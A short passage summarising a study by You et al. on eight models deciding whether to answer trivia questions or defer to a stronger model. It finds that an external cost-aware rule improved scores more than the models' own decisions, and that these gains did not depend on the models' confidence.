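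You et al. tested the benefit of an outside rule directly. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to a stronger model. The researchers then kept all the answers the same and replaced each model's decision with a rule that chose the answer with the higher expected score after costs. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A version that ignored the model's confidence in each answer and used only its average accuracy did at least as well, so the gains came from handling the costs correctly, not from identifying which answers were wrong.
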